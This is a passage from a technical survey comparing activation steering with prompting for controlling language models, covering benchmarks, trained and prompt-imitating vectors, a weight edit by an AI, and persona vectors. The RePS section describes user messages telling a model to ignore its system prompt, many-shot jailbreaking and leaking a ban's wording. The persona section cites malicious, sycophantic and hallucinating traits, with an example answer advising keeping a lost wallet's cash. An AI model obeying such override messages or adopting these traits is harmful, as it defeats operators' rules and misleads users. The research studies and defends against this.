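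−Σ [y log σ(v · h) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(v · h))]

where σ is the sigmoid function.

A **trained steering vector** comes from gradient descent on the model's output. Training adds v to the activations and adjusts it to make the example answers more probable, by minimising

−Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens; h ← h + v)

where x is the instruction and y_t is token t of an answer that contains the concept.

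A **sparse-autoencoder direction** needs no examples of the particular concept. The autoencoder computes a long list of mostly zero intensities, z, from an activation and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = g(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

The function g sets small values to zero. Each row of W_dec is one direction from the dictionary, and the researchers steered with the row whose description matched the concept.

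Wu, Arora and colleagues' own method, **ReFT-r1**, trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It first measures how strongly each token's activation points along v:

a_i = max(0, h_i · v)

It then averages the k largest of these values, multiplies v by the average, and adds the result to the activations. The training loss is the same as for the trained steering vector, plus a penalty on all the other a_i so that v responds to only a few tokens.

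### Prompting against the rest

The table also includes three fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns a transformation of the activations on the prompt's tokens. The change it makes depends on the activation, so it isn't limited to adding a fixed vector.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
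|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Principal component | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
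| Trained steering vector | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

LoReFT practically tied with prompting on the smaller model, but prompting scored well above every other method on the larger one. ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, but only 37% as high as prompting at layer 31 of the larger one.

An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so these averages also set an upper limit on the share of such answers. At layer 20 of the smaller model, at most 18% of the answers steered with a difference in means avoided a zero on all three ratings. Prompting also failed often, with at least one zero in at least 27% of its answers at that site.

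The Llama 2 Chat vectors, which often moved multiple-choice answers more than a system prompt did, were also calculated as a difference in means. The method's poor result on AxBench doesn't contradict those findings. Choosing between two given answers requires only a shift in probability, whereas AxBench requires the model to write new text that satisfies three conditions. AxBench also used more elaborate prompts and less closely matched training examples.

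### Reading a concept and writing it

In a second contest, each method had to detect whether a text contained the concept. For vectors, the researchers took the dot product of v with the activation at every token and used the largest value as the text's score. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the scores for both contests, averaged over the four sites.

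| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | – |
| Trained steering vector | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by description | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Principal component | 0.65 | 0.11 |

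Probes detected concepts as well as any other method but were among the worst at steering. Earlier examples showed this difference between detecting a property and intervening on it in single cases, and AxBench shows it across 2,000 concepts.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and n is random noise. The ideal probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and leaves s. The concept changes only the first number, but steering with (1, −1) would also lower the second, which may disturb something unrelated. The difference in means gives (1, 0), because the noise averages out. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a brain imaging paper that makes the same point about the weights of linear classifiers. This is partly why they steer with the rows of W_dec, which rebuild the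 activation, instead of the encoder weights, which only detect features.

Comparing the two autoencoder rows tests whether bad descriptions caused the weak results. Using the labelled examples to pick the direction that best detected each concept raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering.

### Training vectors on preferences

The trained steering vector came last in the original comparison because of how the researchers had trained it. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the same basic objective but tuned the settings carefully and multiplied the vector by a randomly chosen strength at each training step. Scores on the same four sites rose from nearly zero to between 0.57 and 0.79.

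They then changed the objective as well. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses two answers to each instruction, y_c with the concept and y without it. With the vector added, training widens the gap

Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) log p(y_c) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds y_c much less likely than y. Wu, Yu and colleagues include it because steering often asks for text that the model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. An earlier preference method penalised departures from the unsteered model, and it scored only about 0.2.

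A second part of the training removes the concept. If an activation has a positive component along v, the method subtracts it,

h ← h − [max(0, h · v)/‖v‖²] v

and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer y in that condition. The same vector thus learns both to introduce the concept and to mark what must go to suppress it.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
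|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector, standard objective | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The last two columns are for Gemma 3 models, which were tested on 100 concepts with answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128, so their scores are not comparable with the others. A RePS vector beat prompting only at layer 10 of the smallest model and reached 58 to 83% of the prompting score at the other sites. The RePS objective helped less on the largest models, where it improved on standard training by 0.01 and 0.04. LoRA scored higher than a single vector on the 2-billion-weight model, about the same at layer 31 of the 9-billion-weight model, and lower at layer 20 of that model and on both Gemma 3 models.

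Prompting also outscored steering when the task was to keep a concept out of the answer. The instructions were meant to elicit the concept, and the judge's concept rating was reversed so that answers with less of the concept rated higher. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a prompt forbidding the concept scored 1.26 and the RePS vector scored 1.03.

Vectors generally overtook prompts when users tried to override the ban. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 rule-like concepts, such as including a telephone number, and wrote user messages that told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 12-billion-weight model the prompt scored 0.43 and the vector 0.87, and on the 27-billion-weight model they scored 0.28 and 0.73. At layer 31 of the 9-billion-weight model, however, the vector scored slightly lower than the prompt. The better a model follows instructions, the better it also follows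 an instruction to disregard earlier ones. Users have no way to subtract a vector, though they can write a message that contradicts a written rule.

On the 12-billion-parameter model, the vector resisted many-shot jailbreaking much better than a ban at the start of the prompt. It did about as well as a ban placed after the user's message, but the model tended to reveal the wording of a ban placed there.

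### A network that writes vectors

All the methods above except the sparse autoencoder need new training data for every concept. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to turn a written description of the desired change, such as an instruction to use C++ syntax, into a vector to add to the main model. They trained it on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench's sources by gradient descent on the steered model's answers.

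They built three versions. The first reads only the description, so it gives each concept one fixed vector. The second also reads the user's message. The third reads the description and attends to the main model's activations on the message, so it computes a different vector for each message.

| Method | 2B, seen concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, seen concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
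| Prompting | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Description only | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Description and message | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Description and activations | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

On new test questions, the best version matched prompting for concepts from its training set. For new concepts, it reached 80% of the prompting score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one. That beat ReFT-r1, even though ReFT-r1 had trained on the test concepts. Performance on new concepts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts.

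Prompts may do so well partly because the model can adapt its response to each question. Given the prompt "mention apple trees", a model can work them naturally into a recipe in one way and into a letter in another, while a fixed vector makes the same addition in both cases. A fixed vector reached about 70% of the prompting score on seen concepts, and a vector fitted to the question closed the gap. However, the third version also differed from the first in how much it could compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the question.

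HyperSteer also gives up some of the advantages of steering vectors, because it needs a description in words, like a prompt, and adds a second large computation. The second network began as a copy of the main model with some of its later layers removed, and starting from random weights gave clearly worse results. HyperSteer's success shows that a single added vector can carry enough information to match a prompt on these tasks, provided that a network nearly as capable as the main model computes the vector for each question.

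### Sparse autoencoders reconsidered

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had undersold sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from language models that guess what a direction represents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched directions to the tags that people had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law:

1. Run Gemma 2 9B on the posts and compute the share of tokens in each post on which a direction is active.
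2. Predict that a post has a given tag if this share exceeds a threshold.
3. Score how well the predictions match the real tags, counting both missed posts and false alarms.
4. Drop rare tags and directions that seem to have little effect on the output.
5. Keep up to 50 of the best matches per forum.

To steer, they fixed the intensity of the chosen direction at a value between 100 and 575 on every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged. On several forums, the resulting scores were about as high as LoRA's in the original contest (0.60 and 0.58 on this model), but they acknowledge that the scores were still below those for prompting. Randomly chosen directions with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

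The result shows that some directions steer much better than the average suggested, but it comes from a different kind of test. AxBench gives each method a concept to produce, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for directions that matched some common tag well and kept the best. "Baseball" is also an easier target than many machine-written descriptions, and prompting scored higher on the new concepts too. AxBench also tried to select better directions, but it needed one for every concept on its list, and steering did not improve.

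Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each direction, but AxBench also chose one for each concept, so this cannot explain the higher scores. They count this among their advantages over AxBench because they wrongly say it used a single strength for all.

The gap between autoencoder directions and prompts mostly closed when only the concept was rated, so the directions did bring in the right topic. Loss of relevance or fluency kept their overall scores down. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with such directions as "controlled damage", which they consider more useful for checking what a direction represents than for running a product.

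### Single neurons

The model's own neurons are a still simpler source of steering vectors. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed output vector, which it multiplies by its current activation and adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. They selected neurons in open-weight models by reading the passages that activate them and the tokens that their output vectors promote. Steering with these vectors changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and required no training or labelled examples.

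Researchers had largely abandoned single neurons because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases it promotes the token "John". A steering vector only needs a consistent effect on the output, so the mixture of inputs matters less.

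Arora, Wu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on AxBench, report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Together these findings weaken the case for training a large dictionary just to obtain steering directions. They do not show that neurons can compete with prompts, because Shone and Dunlap ranked neurons against trained methods, whose AxBench scores varied from near zero to above prompting.

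### What the benchmark favours

AxBench gives prompting some advantages. Each concept begins as a short English description, which both the judge and the model that writes the prompt read, whereas most steering methods have to infer the concept from 144 examples. If the description is vague or slightly wrong, the prompt can still match the judge's criteria because both are based on the same text. The models under test were also extensively trained to follow instructions, and prompting uses that training directly.

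Many of the concepts are also tied to particular words. A classifier that only counts words detected them with an AUROC of 0.91, nearly as well as the best methods that use activations. A request to mention apple trees, for example, is easy to follow and verify. Results on such concepts may not carry over to a trait like sycophancy, which depends on how an answer relates to the user's opinion.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers and the prompts, and then judged the results. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that it had rated 0 for the concept even though they matched the description. In a small trial with Danish undergraduates, the human ratings were sometimes higher than the model's, but there was no clear sign that the judge preferred one method over another. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one mistaken 0 reduces the score of an otherwise good answer to 0. Such mistakes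 lower the scores of all methods, but they change the ranking only if they affect some methods more often than others.

Prompting improved more than most steering methods did from the 2-billion-weight model to the 9-billion-weight model, probably because larger models follow instructions better. Steering vectors reached a little over 80% of the prompting score on both the 12-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 models, so the gap did not keep growing between those sizes. All of these models are very small by 2026 standards, and they come from a single family.

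The original benchmark tests only whether steering can insert a named concept into a short answer. It does not test whether a vector can remove a behaviour learned in training or set a trait to an intermediate level. It also omits states that an instruction would disturb. For example, telling a model to forget that it may be under test brings up the subject of tests. The only side effects it measures are on relevance and fluency, so a vector that made the model worse at arithmetic would lose no points on most questions. None of the original methods learned from the winning prompt, although a researcher with access to the model can record all the prompt's effects on its activations and train an intervention to imitate them.

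## Interventions built to imitate a prompt

Most of the vectors in the original AxBench comparison came from example answers. Other methods start from the change a written instruction makes to a model's activations and try to reproduce it without the instruction.

### Vectors for instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this approach in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. They ran a model on requests with and without an instruction and computed

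v = mean[h(request with instruction)] − mean[h(request alone)]

This is a difference in means in which the two inputs differ only by the instruction. They added v at one layer and adjusted the strength at each token. If v has length 1, the dot product h · v measures how far an activation already points along v. Let m be the average of this value when the instruction is present. The strength that brings an activation up to the average is

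α = m − h · v

so an activation that is already there receives nothing. Stolfo and colleagues applied their method to the format and length of answers and to words an answer should contain.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran the method on twelve types of formatting instruction from IFEval, a test that uses a script to check whether an answer follows the instruction. The table shows the share of answers that did.

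| Model | Neither | Vector only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The vector alone achieved between a quarter and a half of the improvement from the written instruction. It was more useful when combined with the instruction, although on Phi-3 mini the combination lowered the coherence rating from 84.6 to 79.3 out of 100. Five of the twelve instruction types contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write. A vector averaged over requests for two and three sections cannot specify which number the user wants.

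### What a prompt does at each token

To see what such vectors miss, Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect directly. They let a model answer a prompt that contained an instruction. They then placed the same answer after the original prompt, without the instruction, and compared the activations from the two runs. The effect on token i of the answer y is

Δ_i = h_i(x′, y) − h_i(x, y)

where x′ is the prompt with the instruction and x is the prompt without it. Adding Δ_i to each answer token's activation in the second run would reproduce the first run exactly at that layer.

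A constant vector could do the same only if every Δ_i had the same direction and length, but the lengths vary a great deal. When Heyman and Vandeputte instructed Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly affected some tokens of the answer and had almost no effect on others. The effect was consistently stronger at sentence boundaries and at "branching points", where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. This is plausible because a model has more ways to begin a sentence than to finish a stock phrase. The additive equation for steering and examples does not capture this variation, since it predicts one answer at a time rather than a long text.

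They also measured how much each layer added to the effect. Earlier researchers had searched for the best single layer for steering three models towards three traits. In eight of these nine cases, the best layer was either the last one at which the prompt made a large contribution or the one directly after it. This suggests that middle layers work well partly because the model has processed most of the instruction by that depth and still has enough layers left to act on it.

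### A vector with a variable strength

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a replacement for the prompt that keeps a single direction but computes the strength from each activation:

h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

They learn w, b and v from data, and α still sets the overall strength. Suppose w · h + b is −2, 0.5 and 4 on three tokens. With α = 1, these tokens receive 0, 0.5 and 4 times v, whereas a constant vector with the same total would add 1.5 times v to each. Attention is similar, because how much a token takes in from an instruction depends on a dot product computed partly from the token's own activation.

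The researchers compared two training objectives. The first is imitation, which minimises the squared difference between steered and prompted activations at the chosen layer and all later ones:

L = Σ ‖h_steered − h_prompted‖²

The second maximises the probability of the prompted answer without taking the intermediate activations into account. For the trait and formatting tests, the training data favoured answers in which the prompt had worked and the text was coherent, so the replacement could in principle do better than the prompt it imitates.

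They first tested how strongly answers displayed three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The traits and questions come from *Persona Vectors*, which the next section covers. Steering can always increase a trait by making answers less coherent, so the table compares trait scores, out of 100, at the coherence level of the prompted answers. All the trained methods in the table used the imitation objective.

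| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Variable strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Variable strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Steering with variable strength at every layer beat prompting on all three models, but constant vectors at every layer did nearly as well on the two larger models and better on the smallest. Variable strength made a clear difference only when the researchers steered a single layer, so much of the improvement over an ordinary difference-in-means vector came from the training objective and the larger number of layers.

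AxBench gave a similar result. In the layer 20 tests on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models, the all-layer method with variable strength scored 0.87 and 1.12, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. It expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller model. With steering only at layer 20 of the larger model, a constant vector trained by imitation and one with variable strength both scored 0.90. A difference in means had scored 0.32 there.

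The formatting instructions from IFEval were harder to replace. The researchers fixed α at 1 in this test instead of tuning it.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| Variable strength, one layer, imitation | 29.3% | 39.0% | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| Variable strength, one layer, answer probability | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
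| Constant vectors, all layers, answer probability | 61.9% | 36.9% | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Variable strength, all layers, imitation | 48.8% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 71.3% |
| Variable strength, all layers, answer probability | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |

Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that prompting remains the stronger approach for such instructions. Prompting had the highest average, but it beat every steering method on only two of the four models, Phi-3 mini and Gemma 2 9B. Part of the gap comes from instructions that contain a varying detail. With those instructions excluded, the method in the last row beat prompting on three models.

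Training to imitate the prompt usually worked less well here than training on answer probability. For several types of instruction, the imitation error barely fell during training, which suggests that the prompt's effect on the activations does not lie along one direction. Training on answer probability can still succeed in these cases, since it may produce the same answer through a different change to the activations.

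The researchers also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's effect, using the error ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_method‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖. Leaving the model unchanged gives an error of 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, a constant vector had an error above 1 at the layer where they added it, but the error fell below 1 in later layers, so the model partly corrected the mismatch. From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer method trained by imitation matched the prompted activations more closely than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

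Mishra and colleagues proved that steering and prompts almost never produce identical activations, but the gap between a prompt and its replacement can be smaller than the gap between two prompts with the same meaning. Averaging may explain some of this closeness, because the replacement was trained on five instructions per trait, and the average of several similar effects tends to be closer to each of them than they are to one another.

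### Matching one attention head

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied mathematically when changing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token.

For a token with activation h, the head computes a query q = W_Q h. Each visible token j has a key k_j = W_K h_j and a value v_j = W_V h_j. The head's output is

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d)

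and d is the length of a key. The key determines how much attention a token gets, and the value determines what it contributes.

Appending a prompt token p adds one term to each sum. Steering an existing token t replaces h_t with h_t + r, which changes both its key and its value. The two outputs are equal if the steered token takes over the combined role of t and p:

a_new = a_t + a_p

v_new = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

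For example, suppose t has attention 1 and value 2, p has attention 3 and value 6, and the rest of the text has attention 4 and value 1. With the prompt token, the output is (1·2 + 3·6 + 4·1)/8 = 3. Replacing t and p with a single token that has attention 4 and value 5 gives the same output, (4·5 + 4·1)/8 = 3.

Moving h_t part of the way towards h_p produces the right value, because values depend linearly on activations. But the token's attention will generally be wrong. Correcting it requires a direction z that changes the attention without changing the value. Zhu and Zhu prove that a matching r exists if there is such a direction, meaning a z with

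W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

A head's value vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than the activations, so many directions satisfy the first part, and the second part should rarely rule out all of them.

This result does not show that prompting and steering are equivalent for a whole model. The vector r depends on the query, and the next token has a different query. The same r still works if the change in the query is perpendicular to both W_K(h_p − h_t) and W_K r, because the attention to t, to p and to the steered token then changes by the same factor. Otherwise, the error can grow in proportion to the new query's distance from the set of queries that meet these conditions. Longer prompts tend to add more such conditions. The proof also holds all other activations fixed, whereas a real prompt token changes the activations of every later token as the text passes through the layers.

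Zhu and Zhu tested the prediction on OLMo 3 7B, which includes the normalisation and position encoding that the theory omits. When they fitted a vector to one query, the error was very small at that query and grew with distance from the matching set. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

### Steering one token and stopping

A prompt influences later tokens only through attention and the text the model goes on to write. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested whether a vector could work without being added at every token. In Prefix Steering, they add an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and the model generates the rest without it. Activation Addition had also steered only a few positions.

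A single addition can be made stronger to compensate for its short duration. If steering at n positions with strength α has a certain effect on a head, steering only position j has approximately the same effect at strength

β = α (a_1 + … + a_n) / a_j

as long as the vector has little influence on the attention itself. If all positions receive equal attention, replacing ten additions with one takes ten times the strength. In a test with 128 positions, the predicted β matched the head's output better than the other strengths they tried. But a close match may also reproduce the damage done by continuous steering, so they chose the final strengths by their effect on behaviour and capability.

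The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The models were steered by adding vectors and by COAST, which rotates the activation towards the steering direction without changing its length. Three tasks concerned the content of answers: refusing harmful requests, expressing a given sentiment and being polite. In the other two, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and give its final answer either in a box or as plain text. The measure of capability was either the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or the share of mathematics problems solved.

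Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of continuous steering and preserved more of the models' capability, though continuous steering gave stronger control in some settings. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one but somewhat reduced accuracy. Neither gradually fading the vector out nor adapting its strength consistently improved both control and capability compared with steering only a short prefix.

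Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use a box follows that tendency, while an instruction to use plain text goes against it. If this is right, steering is most useful when a request conflicts with a model's learned defaults.

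One addition can produce a whole refusal if it changes the first word. In one example, the steered model answered a request for drug synthesis instructions with "Sorry", and a refusal follows naturally from that word. The formatting tasks are more surprising because the model works through the problem before it reaches the final answer. The experiments don't show whether the vector changed an internal state that persists or changed the early text in a way that influenced the ending.

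In the coin-toss experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues, two of the three models lost most of the effect of adding the vector once after new tosses, which were evidence about the quantity the vector had changed. Here the only new text was the model's own continuation, which seldom contained anything that would end the behaviour.

### Learning when to push

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, also computed the strength from the activation, but they learned it separately from the direction. At each layer they applied

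h ← h + (c · h + c₀) d

where d is a direction taken from a probe. They trained each probe on 50 to 200 labelled prompts and then kept d fixed. A handful of example answers, ten per task, served to train c and c₀, which they call the sensing vector. Unlike the strength in Heyman and Vandeputte's formula, this one can be negative.

The eleven tasks included translating, writing C++ code and reasoning step by step, and the prompts did not mention the target behaviour. The table shows average accuracy with fixed and computed strengths, first for the probe's direction and then for a random direction.

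| Model | Probe direction, fixed | Probe direction, computed | Random direction, fixed | Random direction, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 35.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 22.9% | 46.5% |

The accuracy gains were concentrated in step-by-step mathematics (42% to 76%) and translation (43% to 65%). Accuracy barely changed on positive sentiment and fell from 82% to 77% on ornate vocabulary. The fixed strength was the same at every layer, while the sensing vectors set a separate strength for each layer, so the table does not isolate the effect of adapting the strength to the text.

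A computed strength also allows opposite changes within one answer, whereas a fixed vector pushes every part the same way. In a demonstration, the steered model filled in a form with several fields, making the sentiment of one more positive and another more negative.

On Qwen, a random direction with a learned strength did better than the probe's direction with a fixed strength. Much of what was learned in training must therefore be stored in c, and later layers can evidently use a signal along an arbitrary direction. So good steering with such a method is weak evidence that d represents the behaviour. Hsu and colleagues rely on a separate test for that, in which the probe directions detected the relevant concepts with 93 to 97% accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with about 66 to 68% for random directions.

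### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A similar formula describes a widely discussed experiment from November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

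The unedited model often repeated the same few lines of reasoning. On 93% of the problems it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer, and the edit reduced this to 33%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed how it works:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of some productive reasoning and a version that loops.
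2. It subtracted the mean activation on the productive texts from the mean on the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This is the loop direction u.
3. It chose 64 neurons in each of two MLP layers. Neuron j has the output vector w_j and the activation m_j.
4. It replaced each chosen w_j with w_j − 6(u · w_j)u.

If an output vector had a component of a along u, the edit changed it to −5a, so a neuron that had pushed towards looping now pushed away from it five times as strongly. The edited layer adds the following to the residual stream, compared with the original:

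(s · m) u, where s_j = −6(u · w_j) for the chosen neurons and 0 for the rest

The edit adds a difference in means with a strength that depends on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe it in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* as a special case of context-dependent steering, built into the weights. Training a sensing vector for the same direction improved the results further. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than the small model's own output.

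The direction mattered in this case. In Astra's trials on practice problems, removing the component along u from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while the same operation with a random direction gave 12.5%. Barry kept Astra's direction but calculated s with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The constraints required a push away from u of at least a set size on looping tokens and almost no push on productive ones. The resulting edit matched Astra's while changing about an eighth as many weights.

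Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that much of the improvement did not even require the intervention to depend on the activation. He fine-tuned up to 139,750 weights, chosen by the size of their gradients, on the model's own correct answers. The changes mostly affected parts of the activation that hardly vary, so they acted almost like constant vectors. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those parts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but Astra's did better at 32,768 tokens. Combining the two worked best.

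The baseline in these experiments was the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), Qwen's makers ship this model with thinking switched off. With thinking off, the unedited model already scored about as well as the edited one did with thinking on.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | Reported by |
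|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.9% | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit | 48.1% | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit, repeated | 50.9% | Barry |
| Astra's direction, strengths from linear programming | 51.7% | Barry |
| Astra's edit, repeated | 52.1% | Syed |
| Fine-tuned edit | 45.6 to 45.7% | Syed |
| Astra's edit and the fine-tuned edit at half strength | 62.2% | Syed |
| Unedited, thinking off | 44 to 52% | Novaknown |

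Astra's edit thus helped mostly by preventing looping, which a change of setting also prevents. When Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the model's mathematics score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

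## Persona vectors: measuring and changing character traits

A vector that reproduces the effect of an instruction can also measure how strongly a model already shows that effect. In *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this idea to three character traits that developers want to keep out of their models: malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination. They used the vectors to predict a trait before the model answers, suppress it while the model runs, prevent fine-tuning from instilling it, and find the training data responsible for it.

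### From a description to a vector

The method is automated and needs only a written description of the trait:

1. A frontier model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
2. The model under study answers 20 questions under each prompt.
3. A judge model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Only coherent answers that match their prompt count.
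4. At each layer, the researchers take the difference in means between the answers with the trait and those without it, averaging over all the tokens of each answer.

The vector thus comes from free text that the model wrote. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an evil answer, in which the model advises a user who has found a neighbour's lost wallet to take the cash and return the wallet empty.

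The procedure scales easily because no human has to write examples. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic", with 2,400 answers for each side of each trait. The procedure fails when a model won't produce any examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports this failure in 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, mostly for harmful traits, which safety researchers would most want to measure.

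Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo 3 7B at 17 points during its initial training on general text. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of that training, though humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, although they pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity about 0.3). Fine-tuning that makes a model malicious may therefore strengthen a trait the model has represented almost from the start.

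### Predicting a trait and subtracting it

To predict a trait, a researcher measures how far an activation points along the persona vector before the model has written anything. *Neural Transparency* (2025) does this for custom chatbots, using the activation a at the last token of the system prompt:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

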